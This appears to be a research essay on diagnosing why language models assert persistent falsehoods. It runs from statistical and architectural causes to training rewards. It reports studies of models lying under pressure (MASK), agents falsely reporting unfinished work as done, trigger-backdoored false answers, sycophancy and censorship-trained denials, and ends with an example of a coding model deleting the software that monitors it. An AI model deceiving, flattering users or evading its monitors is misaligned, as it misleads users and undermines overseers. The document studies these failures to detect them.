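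The argument does not depend on tokens, layers or next-word prediction, so it applies to any architecture. False text in the training data would only add to the errors.

### What calibration assumes

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model puts 40% of its output on statements above the threshold, but those statements make up only 30% of the training text, scaling down their probabilities would make the model better at predicting the text. Pretraining optimizes for this kind of improvement.

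A model that escapes the bound by always replying "I don't know" is badly calibrated in this sense. It always outputs a phrase that the training text rarely uses for birthdays, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. The bound therefore describes models that have only been pretrained. Whether a finished assistant still guesses depends on what its later training rewarded.

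The rule about rare facts comes from a second theorem. It assumes that the answers follow no pattern, and it says that with 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose question comes up exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the people in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more who didn't appear at all, and sr estimates how often the next question will be about one of them. The unavoidable errors therefore fall on people the model has never read about. People who appear once are a way of counting them.

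When 20% of birthdays appear once, the bound guarantees an error rate of about 20% only for large collections. With a million examples, the third term is 0.12 and the guaranteed rate is only about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 18%. No design could do much better than the bound, and Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that does not do much worse, with an error rate of roughly sr.

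### Scattered guesses and stable falsehoods

The birthday theorem bounds the total probability a model gives to errors, but not how that probability is divided among them, so it is of limited use for investigating a persistent false belief. When the facts have no pattern, a calibrated model spreads this probability over hundreds of dates, and its answers change from one sample to the next, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Always picking the most probable token can make such a guess look stable, so the tester should sample with some randomness and also reword the question.

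A false belief is stable only when the truth is an exception to a pattern. Suppose the training text shows that nineteen familiar sea animals have an emoji and doesn't mention the twentieth. A reasonable learner would be about 95% sure that the twentieth has one too. That confidence is well calibrated, because calibration is an average over many questions and most guesses of this kind are right. But if the twentieth animal is the exception, the learner will be wrong about it every time.

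When a model is wrong about an exception to a pattern, a tester without access to the training text can ask it about other exceptions to the same pattern, preferably obscure ones that nobody spreads rumours about. If the model gets them wrong in the same way, it has probably overextended the pattern. If it errs on only one famous exception, false text about that exception is more likely to be the cause. Anyone able to train the model can also add accurate documents about the exception without changing the network. This should correct an error caused by a statistical limit, but it should also correct one that arose because accurate text was missing or outnumbered by false text, so the tester still needs to search the training text to tell these causes apart.

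### When a network can't represent the answer

The clearest architectural limit in Kalai and colleagues' paper concerns the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Using more of the sentence as context removes the problem.

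To generalise the example, Kalai and colleagues define opt(G) as the lowest misjudgement rate that any setting of a network's weights could achieve. If opt(G) is high, the network can't perform well however it is trained. If it is low and the model still errs, better weights exist but training didn't produce them. Kalai and colleagues call both cases a "poor model", but the first needs a new network, while the second may need only better training. Nobody can calculate opt(G) for a modern language model, so experiments are needed to tell the two cases apart.

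Some questions are too hard for any practical network, whatever its design. For example, no such network can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key. The only good answer to these questions is "I don't know".

### Counting letters

Letter counting is the usual example of an architectural limit, supposedly because tokens hide the letters from the network. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the model had to give it as the next token. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread fairly evenly over the three.

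The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read the count from the models' activations and tested them on words the classifiers had not seen. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In one Qwen model, they were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. So information about the letters does reach the model despite tokenization, and the errors arise later.

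To find out where the models go wrong, Datta and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the final layer, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's habitual answer of 1 gained about 30% in probability, and the comparable gain for Llama was about 7%. They call this suppression and conclude that the models compute the right count and then override it.

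The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is better than for the second. The logit-lens figures come from about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong. The wrong answer therefore has to be ahead by the last layer, so some late movement towards it is unsurprising. A comparison with correctly answered prompts would help. A model could also store a word's spelling without having counted its letters, and a classifier trained on thousands of words might do the counting itself.

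A further test, *activation patching*, changes the activations directly. The researchers run a clean prompt ("The number of a's in apple is") and a corrupted one ("The number of a's in ada is"). They copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the output moves back:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted).

Here Δ is the model's preference for the clean prompt's correct answer over the alternatives. A restoration of 1 means the copied activation fully restores this preference, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it weakens the preference further. Datta and colleagues found effects of under 5% in many places, but no single attention layer that carried the letter information. One head in Qwen's last layer scored −10% to −15%, which is modest support for the suppression account.

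Datta and colleagues call the failure structural because larger and post-trained versions of the models had it too. But those versions share a basic design and probably much of their training text, so comparing them can't show whether the failure comes from the design or from what the models learned. Fine-tuning one of these networks on letter counting would test this directly. If it learned to answer in one step for new words, the design would not be the cause. Datta and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

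DeepSeek-R1 correctly counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-V3 gets the count wrong, even though both models use the same base network and tokens. This suggests that the architecture can handle the question, at least when the model has several steps to work through it.

### The seahorse emoji and the output layer

When someone asks a chatbot for the seahorse emoji, its reply can falsely claim that the emoji exists and then show a fish or a horse, sometimes followed by a long string of corrections. The architectural explanation accounts well for the wrong emoji but poorly for the false claim.

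The output layer compares the final activation with a stored list of numbers for every token and gives the best match the highest probability. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that, to print any emoji, the model builds an activation that combines the thing with the idea of an emoji. No token matches a seahorse emoji, so the output layer picks the closest one, such as a fish. The researcher Theia Vogel found signs of this with the logit lens. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel saw the late layers assemble something that works like "seahorse + emoji" before the output step turned it into something else. The fish then becomes part of the text the model reads, which helps explain why some models correct themselves and try again.

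Spicker goes too far in concluding that the model's knowledge is correct, that only its vocabulary is lacking, and that more factual training wouldn't help. "There is no seahorse emoji" consists of ordinary tokens, so a model with that information could write it. When heise online put the question to several chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude failed but Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. Gemini and Meta AI also had information about Vogel's blog post, so they had either newer training text or a web search. Either way, the right information was enough for a correct answer, even though the emoji was still missing.

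People also misremember a seahorse emoji, and they have no output layer, so the false belief needs a source other than the missing token. Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* suggests that models either copied the human error or made a reasonable guess. Accurate text might also contribute, since pages about a seahorse emoji proposal that Unicode rejected in 2018 contain the phrase "seahorse emoji". Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) reports that a 1988 Toshiba word processor had a seahorse symbol, which stood in for the dragon of the zodiac, but the site is hesitant to trace the human error to it.

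A tester can separate the two errors by asking whether the emoji exists while forbidding the model to print it. If the model still says yes, the output layer is not responsible for that answer. Asking about other animals that could plausibly have an emoji but don't would then help decide between Vogel's two explanations.

Spicker also describes user reports of models denying that "ununderstandable" is a word, and treats this as the same kind of failure. The comparison is weak, because a model can build that word from ordinary pieces. The word's rarity in the training text is a simpler explanation.

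### Limits on recall and storage

Other proposed limits concern how a network stores and retrieves facts. The best known is the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't supply A when given B. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The finding fits the lookup-table account of fact storage, in which training on "A is B" builds an entry for A but none for B.

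The reversal curse is weaker in current models than its name suggests, but Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions that it persists. It depends on the training data as well as the architecture, because a text that also states the fact in the other direction gives the network the missing entry. This limit alone is unlikely to produce a stable falsehood, because nothing in particular would make a model with no entry for B settle on one wrong answer.

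*Two-step recall* is the ability to combine two stored facts without writing down the intermediate result, as in naming the spouse of the singer of a particular song. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught a Llama model pairs of invented facts in separate documents. The model could combine them when it reasoned in writing, but otherwise did no better than chance. One explanation is that the network has a fixed number of layers for each token, and by the time it has identified the singer, it may already have passed the layers that store facts about singers' spouses. In later experiments by the same group, models could sometimes combine a newly taught fact with one from pretraining, so the failure seems to depend on how the model learned the facts as well as on the number of layers.

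The last proposed limit is *storage capacity*. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks of many sizes on made-up biographies and estimated that a well-trained one stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or roughly 1.6 billion birthdays at about 8.5 bits each. Lack of space is therefore an unlikely reason for a large model to get one well-documented fact wrong.

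A lack of capacity is more plausible in small models and for rare facts, and may partly explain why the smallest model in Calderon and colleagues' tests failed to encode most of the facts. A network short of space would probably keep general patterns, which take little room, and lose the exceptions. That would produce stable falsehoods like those caused by a statistical limit, except that a larger network trained on the same text would get the facts right.

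### Why 9.11 looked bigger than 9.8

In 2024 the research lab Transluce studied a mistake that was common at the time. A Llama model often chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Transluce's inspection tool shows which neurons (single units in the network's layers) are active on a prompt and groups them by the other text that activates them. The groups active on this question included neurons tied to Bible verses and to dates. When the researchers switched off such neurons, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points.

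Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. A model that carries this ordering over to decimals will conclude that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

A reader's comment under *introducing transluce a letter from the founders* describes a similar case, in which Llama answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The reader found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered 2. This was one question with no control, but it suggests that letter-counting errors may also occur because the model misreads what the question is about.

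The 9.8 result can be explained equally well by data or by architecture. The case for data is that the model could only have learned about verses and dates from its training text. The case for architecture is that Llama 3's tokeniser keeps up to three digits together, so the network receives "11" as a single unit to compare with "8". A tokeniser that split numbers into digits would have given it a 1 in the same place as the 8. As with the two towns called Maren, the text may contain no false sentence, and a change to either the text or the tokens might remove the error.

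Transluce's experiment doesn't show whether the training text or the tokenization caused the error, because it changed neither. Transluce switched off parts of a trained network. The result is good evidence that those parts contributed to the error in that network, but it doesn't show how they came to do so. Testing that would require training one model without the verse and date text and another with digit-by-digit tokens, then comparing both with the original.

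Removing neurons also needs controls. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows whether any disturbance would have helped. A second control asks about 9.1 and 9.11, where 9.11 is both the larger decimal and the later verse. If accuracy falls there, the removal may only have made the model pick the shorter number more often. If the verse explanation is right, the altered model should also get worse at saying which of two verses comes later.

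### Changing the network and keeping the data

The most direct test for an architectural limit is to train two networks that differ in one design feature on the same text. As in tests that remove documents, each design needs several training runs.

| What changes | If the falsehood disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | The old tokens hid or merged something the model needed | Tokens alone are not the cause |
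| Number of layers, with total parameters held fixed | The network had too few steps for each token | Depth alone is not the cause |
| Number of parameters | The network lacked space, or learned too slowly from rare text | A statistical limit or false text is more likely |
| Accurate text on the point, with the network unchanged | The text was missing, outvoted or too thin | An architectural limit is more likely |

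Each of these changes alters more than one thing. Splitting words into smaller tokens makes the text longer, so the network also does more computation on each word. Adding layers without adding parameters means making each layer narrower. Larger networks tend to learn more from each exposure to a fact, so an error that disappears with size may have occurred because the fact was rare in the training text.

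Whether a test finds an architectural cause can depend on how often each fact appears in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 and Llama architectures on the same biographies. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times, the two architectures stored similar amounts of information. When each appeared about 100 times, Llama stored less, and the researchers traced the difference to one component of its layers.

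Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can imitate some of these changes in the prompt. Writing a word as D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K gives the model the letters separately. If it then counts them correctly in its next token, the original tokens were at least part of the problem. If it still fails, the tokens were not the only problem. For a question that combines two facts, the tester can put both in the prompt and ask for an immediate answer. If the model succeeds, it can combine the facts but had trouble recalling them.

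Activation patching requires access to the model's weights. It can show that the right answer was present in the network and locate the layer where a wrong one replaced it. Like switching off neurons, though, it is applied to a network that training has already shaped. A late layer may override the right answer because of the architecture, or because doing so improved predictions of the training text. Patching doesn't distinguish between these causes, but it narrows down what a retraining experiment should vary.

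The easiest test is to let the model reason before it answers, but people often overrate the result. If the error disappears, the network may have been short of computing steps, which is an architectural limit, but reasoning does more than add steps. It can help the model recall facts, as it seems to have done in Calderon and colleagues' tests. It also makes the text look more like a worked solution, which may cue an answer learned from textbooks instead of a myth learned from forums. Models that reason at length have usually had extra training too, so DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its weights as well as in the number of steps it takes.

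A fairer comparison tests one model under three conditions: answering at once, answering at once with the relevant facts in the prompt, and reasoning without those facts. If supplying the facts helps as much as reasoning does, the model had trouble recalling them. If only reasoning helps, answering at once probably allows too few steps, especially if harder versions of the question need longer reasoning. If the model reasons that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 but still gives 9.11 as its final answer, neither recall nor the number of steps was the problem, and the tester should look at what its training rewarded.

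## Testing whether training rewarded the falsehood or taught a wrong goal

A model that reasons its way to the right answer and then gives a wrong one has the fact and can use it, so the tester should ask what post-training taught it to do with the fact. Graders may have rewarded the false answer. They may have rewarded only true answers while the model learned some other goal that earned the same rewards. Or the model may assert something it takes to be false because of the effect on the listener. Any of these would explain why the model asserts a falsehood, but there is much less evidence that they also lead it to believe one.

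### Rewards for guessing

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Right-or-wrong grading gives it an expected score of p for answering and 0 for "I don't know", so answering scores higher however small p is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

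If a wrong answer instead costs t/(1−t) points, as they propose, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
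|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

Right-or-wrong grading can produce a persistent falsehood because it rewards a model for making the same guess every time. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and these match how often each kind of answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, choosing among them in those proportions scores 0.345 on average, while always choosing the first scores 0.40. Training on that score pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, which is wrong 60% of the time. Guesses usually change from one sample to the next, so a guess that stayed the same under repeated sampling would look like a belief.

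A tester can check for this by stating the penalty in the prompt and raising t in steps. A model that is bluffing should switch to "I don't know" at a fairly low threshold, and one that believes the falsehood should still assert it at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this sensitivity to the threshold *behavioural calibration*, but don't assume existing models have it. The tester therefore also needs to try the same prompts on facts the model certainly knows and on questions it can only guess at, such as the birthdays of obscure people.

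Kalai and colleagues support the scoring argument with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train the same model under each scoring rule and compare the results.

Published test scores show that more knowledge doesn't automatically reduce guessing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Each wrong answer subtracts one point from that score, so a model trained to maximise it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

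### Rewards for agreeing and persuading

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the human judgements used to train assistants and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Raters also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training on such judgements rewards a model for agreeing with users, so it learns to agree.

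OpenAI had a clear case of this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Preference training can also weaken the connection between what a model believes and what it says, without making it agree with anyone in particular. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They measure it as

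BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a claim and whether it asserts the claim. An honest model scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because lying reliably requires keeping track of the truth. A score near 1 means that the model's assertions have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised the index considerably.

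To test for sycophancy, the tester asks the same question in three separate conversations: one where the user gives no opinion, one where the user asserts the truth, and one where the user asserts the falsehood. If the falsehood is sycophantic, the model's answer should change with the user's opinion. Most persistent false beliefs survive a user who says the opposite, so sycophancy explains them poorly. It could still explain a misconception that nearly all raters share, because the model would then learn to tell everyone the same false thing. That seems uncommon, since Kalai and colleagues cite several findings that post-training *reduces* common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

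### A goal that matched the truth in training

The coin example of goal misgeneralisation comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

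"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards didn't favour either goal. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

"Say what raters accept" is the counterpart of "go to the end" for a model trained to tell the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model trained to answer questions might learn to give whatever answer a human would reach from the available evidence. If raters know the right answer to every training question, this goal earns the same reward as telling the truth. The two goals can lead to different answers when raters are mistaken or can't check.

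A model may assert a falsehood because raters sometimes rewarded it during training, which is reward misspecification, or because the model learned a wrong goal even though raters never rewarded the falsehood, which is goal misgeneralisation. Real training probably has some of both. To tell which one explains a particular falsehood, a developer can have the original graders, human or automatic, score the true answer against the false one. If the false answer scores higher, the developer should correct the reward. If the true answer always scores higher and the model still asserts the falsehood, a wrong goal becomes a serious candidate, though contaminated text or retrieval failure could produce the same result.

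### From false assertions to false beliefs

A model whose goal is to say what raters accept has no obvious need for false beliefs. It can keep the facts it learned in pretraining and not report them when raters would reject them. So a wrong goal can directly explain false assertions, but it can explain false beliefs only if training also changes what the model represents as true.

In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated each of their answers from 0 to 1 in two ways. *Reported belief* is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and *commitment* is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. When told to give false answers, three open models reported an average belief of 0.05 to 0.12 in those answers but a commitment of 0.21 to 0.52. Telling Qwen3-32B to express maximum certainty raised its commitment on one set of questions from 0.44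 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.1. A tester who asks a model "how sure are you?" may therefore be measuring its commitment, and should instead ask how likely the claim is to be true.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 ethically charged scenarios in which the target answer was always the unethical option. The training examples contained no confidence ratings and no instructions to deceive. On two other benchmarks, the model's commitment to its deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, but its reported belief hardly changed. When shown two of its own responses on one of those benchmarks and asked to predict which it would give, it picked the deceptive one 74% of the time, up from 31%. It still recognised deceptive responses as deceptive at least 95% of the time. The training changed what the model was inclined to say, with little effect on what it judged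 to be true.

Asad and colleagues got a different result with another kind of training, in which other researchers had taught published models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. For versions of Gemma and Qwen with the female-name trigger, the average reported belief in their false answers was 0.84 and 0.87, respectively. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods.

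That conclusion is a little too strong. The trigger was still in the prompt when the models rated their answers, so the high rating may be part of the trained reversal. The same models answered at least 90% of questions correctly without the trigger, which means the "belief" would disappear if a question were reworded to leave out the name. Asad and colleagues re-rated other models' deceptive answers in a fresh conversation without the original instructions, and the reported belief in those answers generally stayed low. Repeating that test on the trigger-trained models, with the trigger removed, would show whether they accept the false answers more generally.

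Even so, training a model to prefer bad options did not change its reported beliefs, whereas training it directly on false factual answers did. When post-training does create a false belief, repeated exposure to the claim is therefore the more likely cause, as it is with contaminated text. Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs this way, using synthetic documents and no reward. Evans and colleagues warned of strategic delusion, in which a model comes to believe a rewarded falsehood because it is also rewarded for honesty. That would be a goal-driven route to a false belief, but neither the preference experiment nor the false-answer experiment tested it.

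### Statements under pressure

If a model asserts something it doesn't believe, it should give a different answer once the reason for the falsehood is gone. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark on this idea. Each example has a claim with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a *pressure prompt* that gives the model some reason to misstate it. The procedure is:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt once and record its statement, S.
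2. In neutral conversations, ask the factual question three times. For yes-or-no claims, also ask two related questions.
3. If those answers agree, record them as the model's belief, B. If they conflict, record that it has no belief.
4. Count a lie if S and B differ. Evasions and cases without a belief don't count as lies.

A second model converts the responses to S and B, and it matched hand labels in 86% of 150 cases. In the 2025 results, Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its answer agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time. When Ren and colleagues asked the models to choose between outcomes, those that lied less tended to place more value on honest ones, such as returning a lost wallet (a correlation of −0.52). This fits the idea that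 differences in goals explain some of the lying, but it is only a correlation between two kinds of behaviour.

Later models differ just as much. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses a private set of 500 examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95% for honesty and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 53%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model and 88% for gpt-oss-120b on a more conservative version of the score. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives 95% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

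Claude Mythos 5.1, however, was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to cases in which the system prompt steered the model towards conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing. The model's written reasoning described the claim as false and the request as low-harm, and the model then complied. It was also less sycophantic than its predecessors in Anthropic's automated audit, so a low rate of sycophancy doesn't show that a model will stay truthful under other kinds of pressure.

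"Lie" is too strong a word for some of these responses. Scale Labs reports that 15% to 25% of pressure prompts in most categories, and around half of those about disinformation, explicitly ask for the false position. A model that follows such a request may not be trying to deceive its user, even if the text could deceive someone else. The honesty score also counts evasions and missing beliefs as honest, and these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model could raise its score by knowing less.

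False claims about completed work are closer to what most people mean by lying. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents that use software tools under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often, GPT-6 Astra seldom did, and Claude Opus 5 never did in the cases with a clear verdict. Most models deceived mainly by falsification, and the paper suggests that the more deceptive models may more readily report an intended or unfinished action as a success. A grader that rewards reported success but can't check the work would encourage this, but the benchmark doesn't test how the models were rewarded.

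Researchers can also steer a model towards honesty by altering its activations along an honesty direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 54% to as much as 81%. The gains were largest for facts the model had already learned or been given in the prompt. If such steering removes a falsehood, the model probably had the means to correct it.

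MASK's main limitation for investigating a persistent false belief is that it treats a model's answer to a neutral question as the model's belief. If training taught the model to answer that question falsely too, its statement under pressure will match its recorded belief, and MASK will count it as honest.

### Models trained to deny political facts

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain subjects. The models often refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or say false things about them, even when nobody applies pressure. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether two Qwen3 models still had the facts. The researchers selected 90 questions on 12 subjects from a larger set generated by GPT-5.2. They collected over 1,500 reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an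 uncensored model, and had another model check each one.

Three methods did most to bring out the truth:

- *Plain text completion.* The researchers left out the markers that divide a chat into turns. They had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" had given the official line and an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply.
- *Examples in the prompt.* They put 16 correct answers to unrelated questions before the real one.
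- *Honesty fine-tuning.* They trained the model on honest answers and confessions that had nothing to do with the censored subjects.

Across ten answers per question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the reference facts before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have had them already. Text completion and examples also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B.

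The models could also usually identify their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen model one of its answers as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was truthful nearly as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. Truth probes that they trained on unrelated statements also worked, about as well for the smaller model and less well for the larger one. The models may have partly recognised the style of an official statement, but together the results suggest that the models don't believe many of these falsehoods.

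The way the researchers chose the questions limits what the results show. They started from 960, kept those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, and preferred questions that sometimes got a true answer over ones the model always refused. This selection ensured that the model could answer some of the questions truthfully. No method removed every falsehood. Where the facts never came out, the model may have been too small to learn them, or it may believe the official version.

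Several of the successful methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship, without making the model more honest in general. Filling the prompt with random conversations helped, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. A tester can therefore try these methods without first working out what the model is hiding, but getting the truth this way doesn't show why the model withheld it.

### What goal-related causes predict

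If rewards or goals produced a falsehood, it should change when something relevant to those rewards changes:

| Suspected cause | The falsehood should vary with | What should appear in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded guessing | The stated cost of an error | "I don't know" |
| Sycophancy, or a goal of saying what raters accept | The user's opinions and expertise | The answer this user would accept |
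| Trained denial | The subject, and whether the prompt looks like a chat | The truth, at least in part |
| Deliberate deception | What the listener would do with the answer | The truth, when lying gains nothing |

Of these, only rewarded guessing can happen when the model has no correct answer stored. In the other cases, the correct answer can usually still be recovered from the model, because training changed the response with little need to erase the fact.

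Other causes can produce most of the same patterns. Waight and colleagues found that state-scripted text made a model's answers about China more favourable, especially in Chinese, so a falsehood confined to one subject and one language could come from pretraining data. A model that learned the truth from textbooks and a myth from forums will also give different answers to different audiences. And a model that has trouble retrieving a fact will often produce it when the tester changes the prompt. These patterns therefore make a goal-related cause more likely but don't prove it, and finding out whether a model meant to mislead in a particular conversation requires separate tests.

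A falsehood that came from rewards should be absent when pretraining ends and appear during the stage that used those rewards. This timing is the predicted result that other causes are least likely to produce.

### Comparing training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. By asking each copy the same questions, they can see when the falsehood began. Olmo 3's developers publish checkpoints from each main stage, so outsiders can do this too. Many other open models are available only as a pretrained version and a finished assistant, but comparing those two is still useful.

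A pretrained model doesn't know that it is supposed to answer questions, so the tester should give every checkpoint the same plain text to continue, with a few worked examples at the top. The tester then measures the probability of the true and the false completion, and repeats the measurement for comparable claims that the finished model gets right. Running the belief tests at each checkpoint as well shows whether assertion and belief changed together. In this invented example, the "use" column is how often the model relies on the falsehood in tasks that don't mention it:

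| Checkpoint | Asserts the falsehood | Uses it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 15% | 12% |
| After training on example answers | 18% | 14% |
| After training on rater preferences | 85% | 16% |

Here preference training taught the model to say the falsehood but did little to make the model believe it. A last figure of 75% would have been evidence that preference training also changed the belief, which is the step missing from the argument that goals are the cause. If the first row had already shown 85% and 75%, rewards could not have started the problem, though they might have failed to correct it.

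A falsehood can first appear at a later stage of training than the one that caused it. Suppose a pretrained model gives the false answer a probability of 40% and the true one 35%. Post-training that rewards the best guess could then make the model give the false answer every time. The falsehood would seem to begin in post-training, although pretraining had already made it the most likely answer. The tester should therefore check which answer the pretrained model ranked first, as well as how often the model gave it.

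If the example answers used in post-training state the falsehood, the model may have learned it from them as it would from a web page, without learning a wrong goal. Developers also increasingly mix chat-style material into the later part of pretraining, which blurs the line between the stages. For both reasons, someone has to read the training data from the stage where the change occurred.

Casademunt and colleagues studied finished censored models without a full set of checkpoints, but three of their findings suggest that much of the censorship came from post-training. The censorship was weaker outside the chat format. Further training on an ordinary instruction dataset reduced it, whereas training on that dataset's questions with answers written by DeepSeek lowered honesty. And a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 told far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because the original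 Llama was uncensored. State media in the pretraining text may still have contributed. The obvious next step is to test the pretrained Qwen models on the study's 90 questions.

A developer can also rerun part of the training. It starts from the last checkpoint without the falsehood and repeats the next stage with one change, such as removing the example answers that state the claim or correcting the scores that favoured it. It also repeats the stage unchanged, in case the falsehood arose by chance. If the falsehood returns only in the unchanged runs, the removed examples or the original scores were a cause. This takes far less computation than repeating pretraining, so it is one of the few direct causal tests that are practical on a large model.

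Rerunning a training stage can also show whether the model learned a wrong goal or was only trained to give a particular false answer, using the same method as Langosco and colleagues' random coins. The developer adds a few training questions where the truth is known to differ from what raters would accept, rewards the true answers, and leaves out the subject of the falsehood. If the model had learned to say what raters accept, this should make it more truthful on that subject too. If it improves only on the subjects in the new questions, the cause was probably specific to the original claim, such as a batch of bad examples.

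## Separating mistakes from intent with counterfactual tests

Rerunning a training stage requires checkpoints and training data, which someone investigating a single incident rarely has. They may have only the finished model and a transcript, such as one in which Gemini tells a user that the current date can't be right. They can still change the situation and see whether the model does the same thing again.

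*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation *model forensics*. It counts a bad action as *misalignment* if the model knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a *mistake* if the model caused harm without realising it. The right fix depends on which it was. Suppose a coding model deletes the software that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. But if it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way round the filter.

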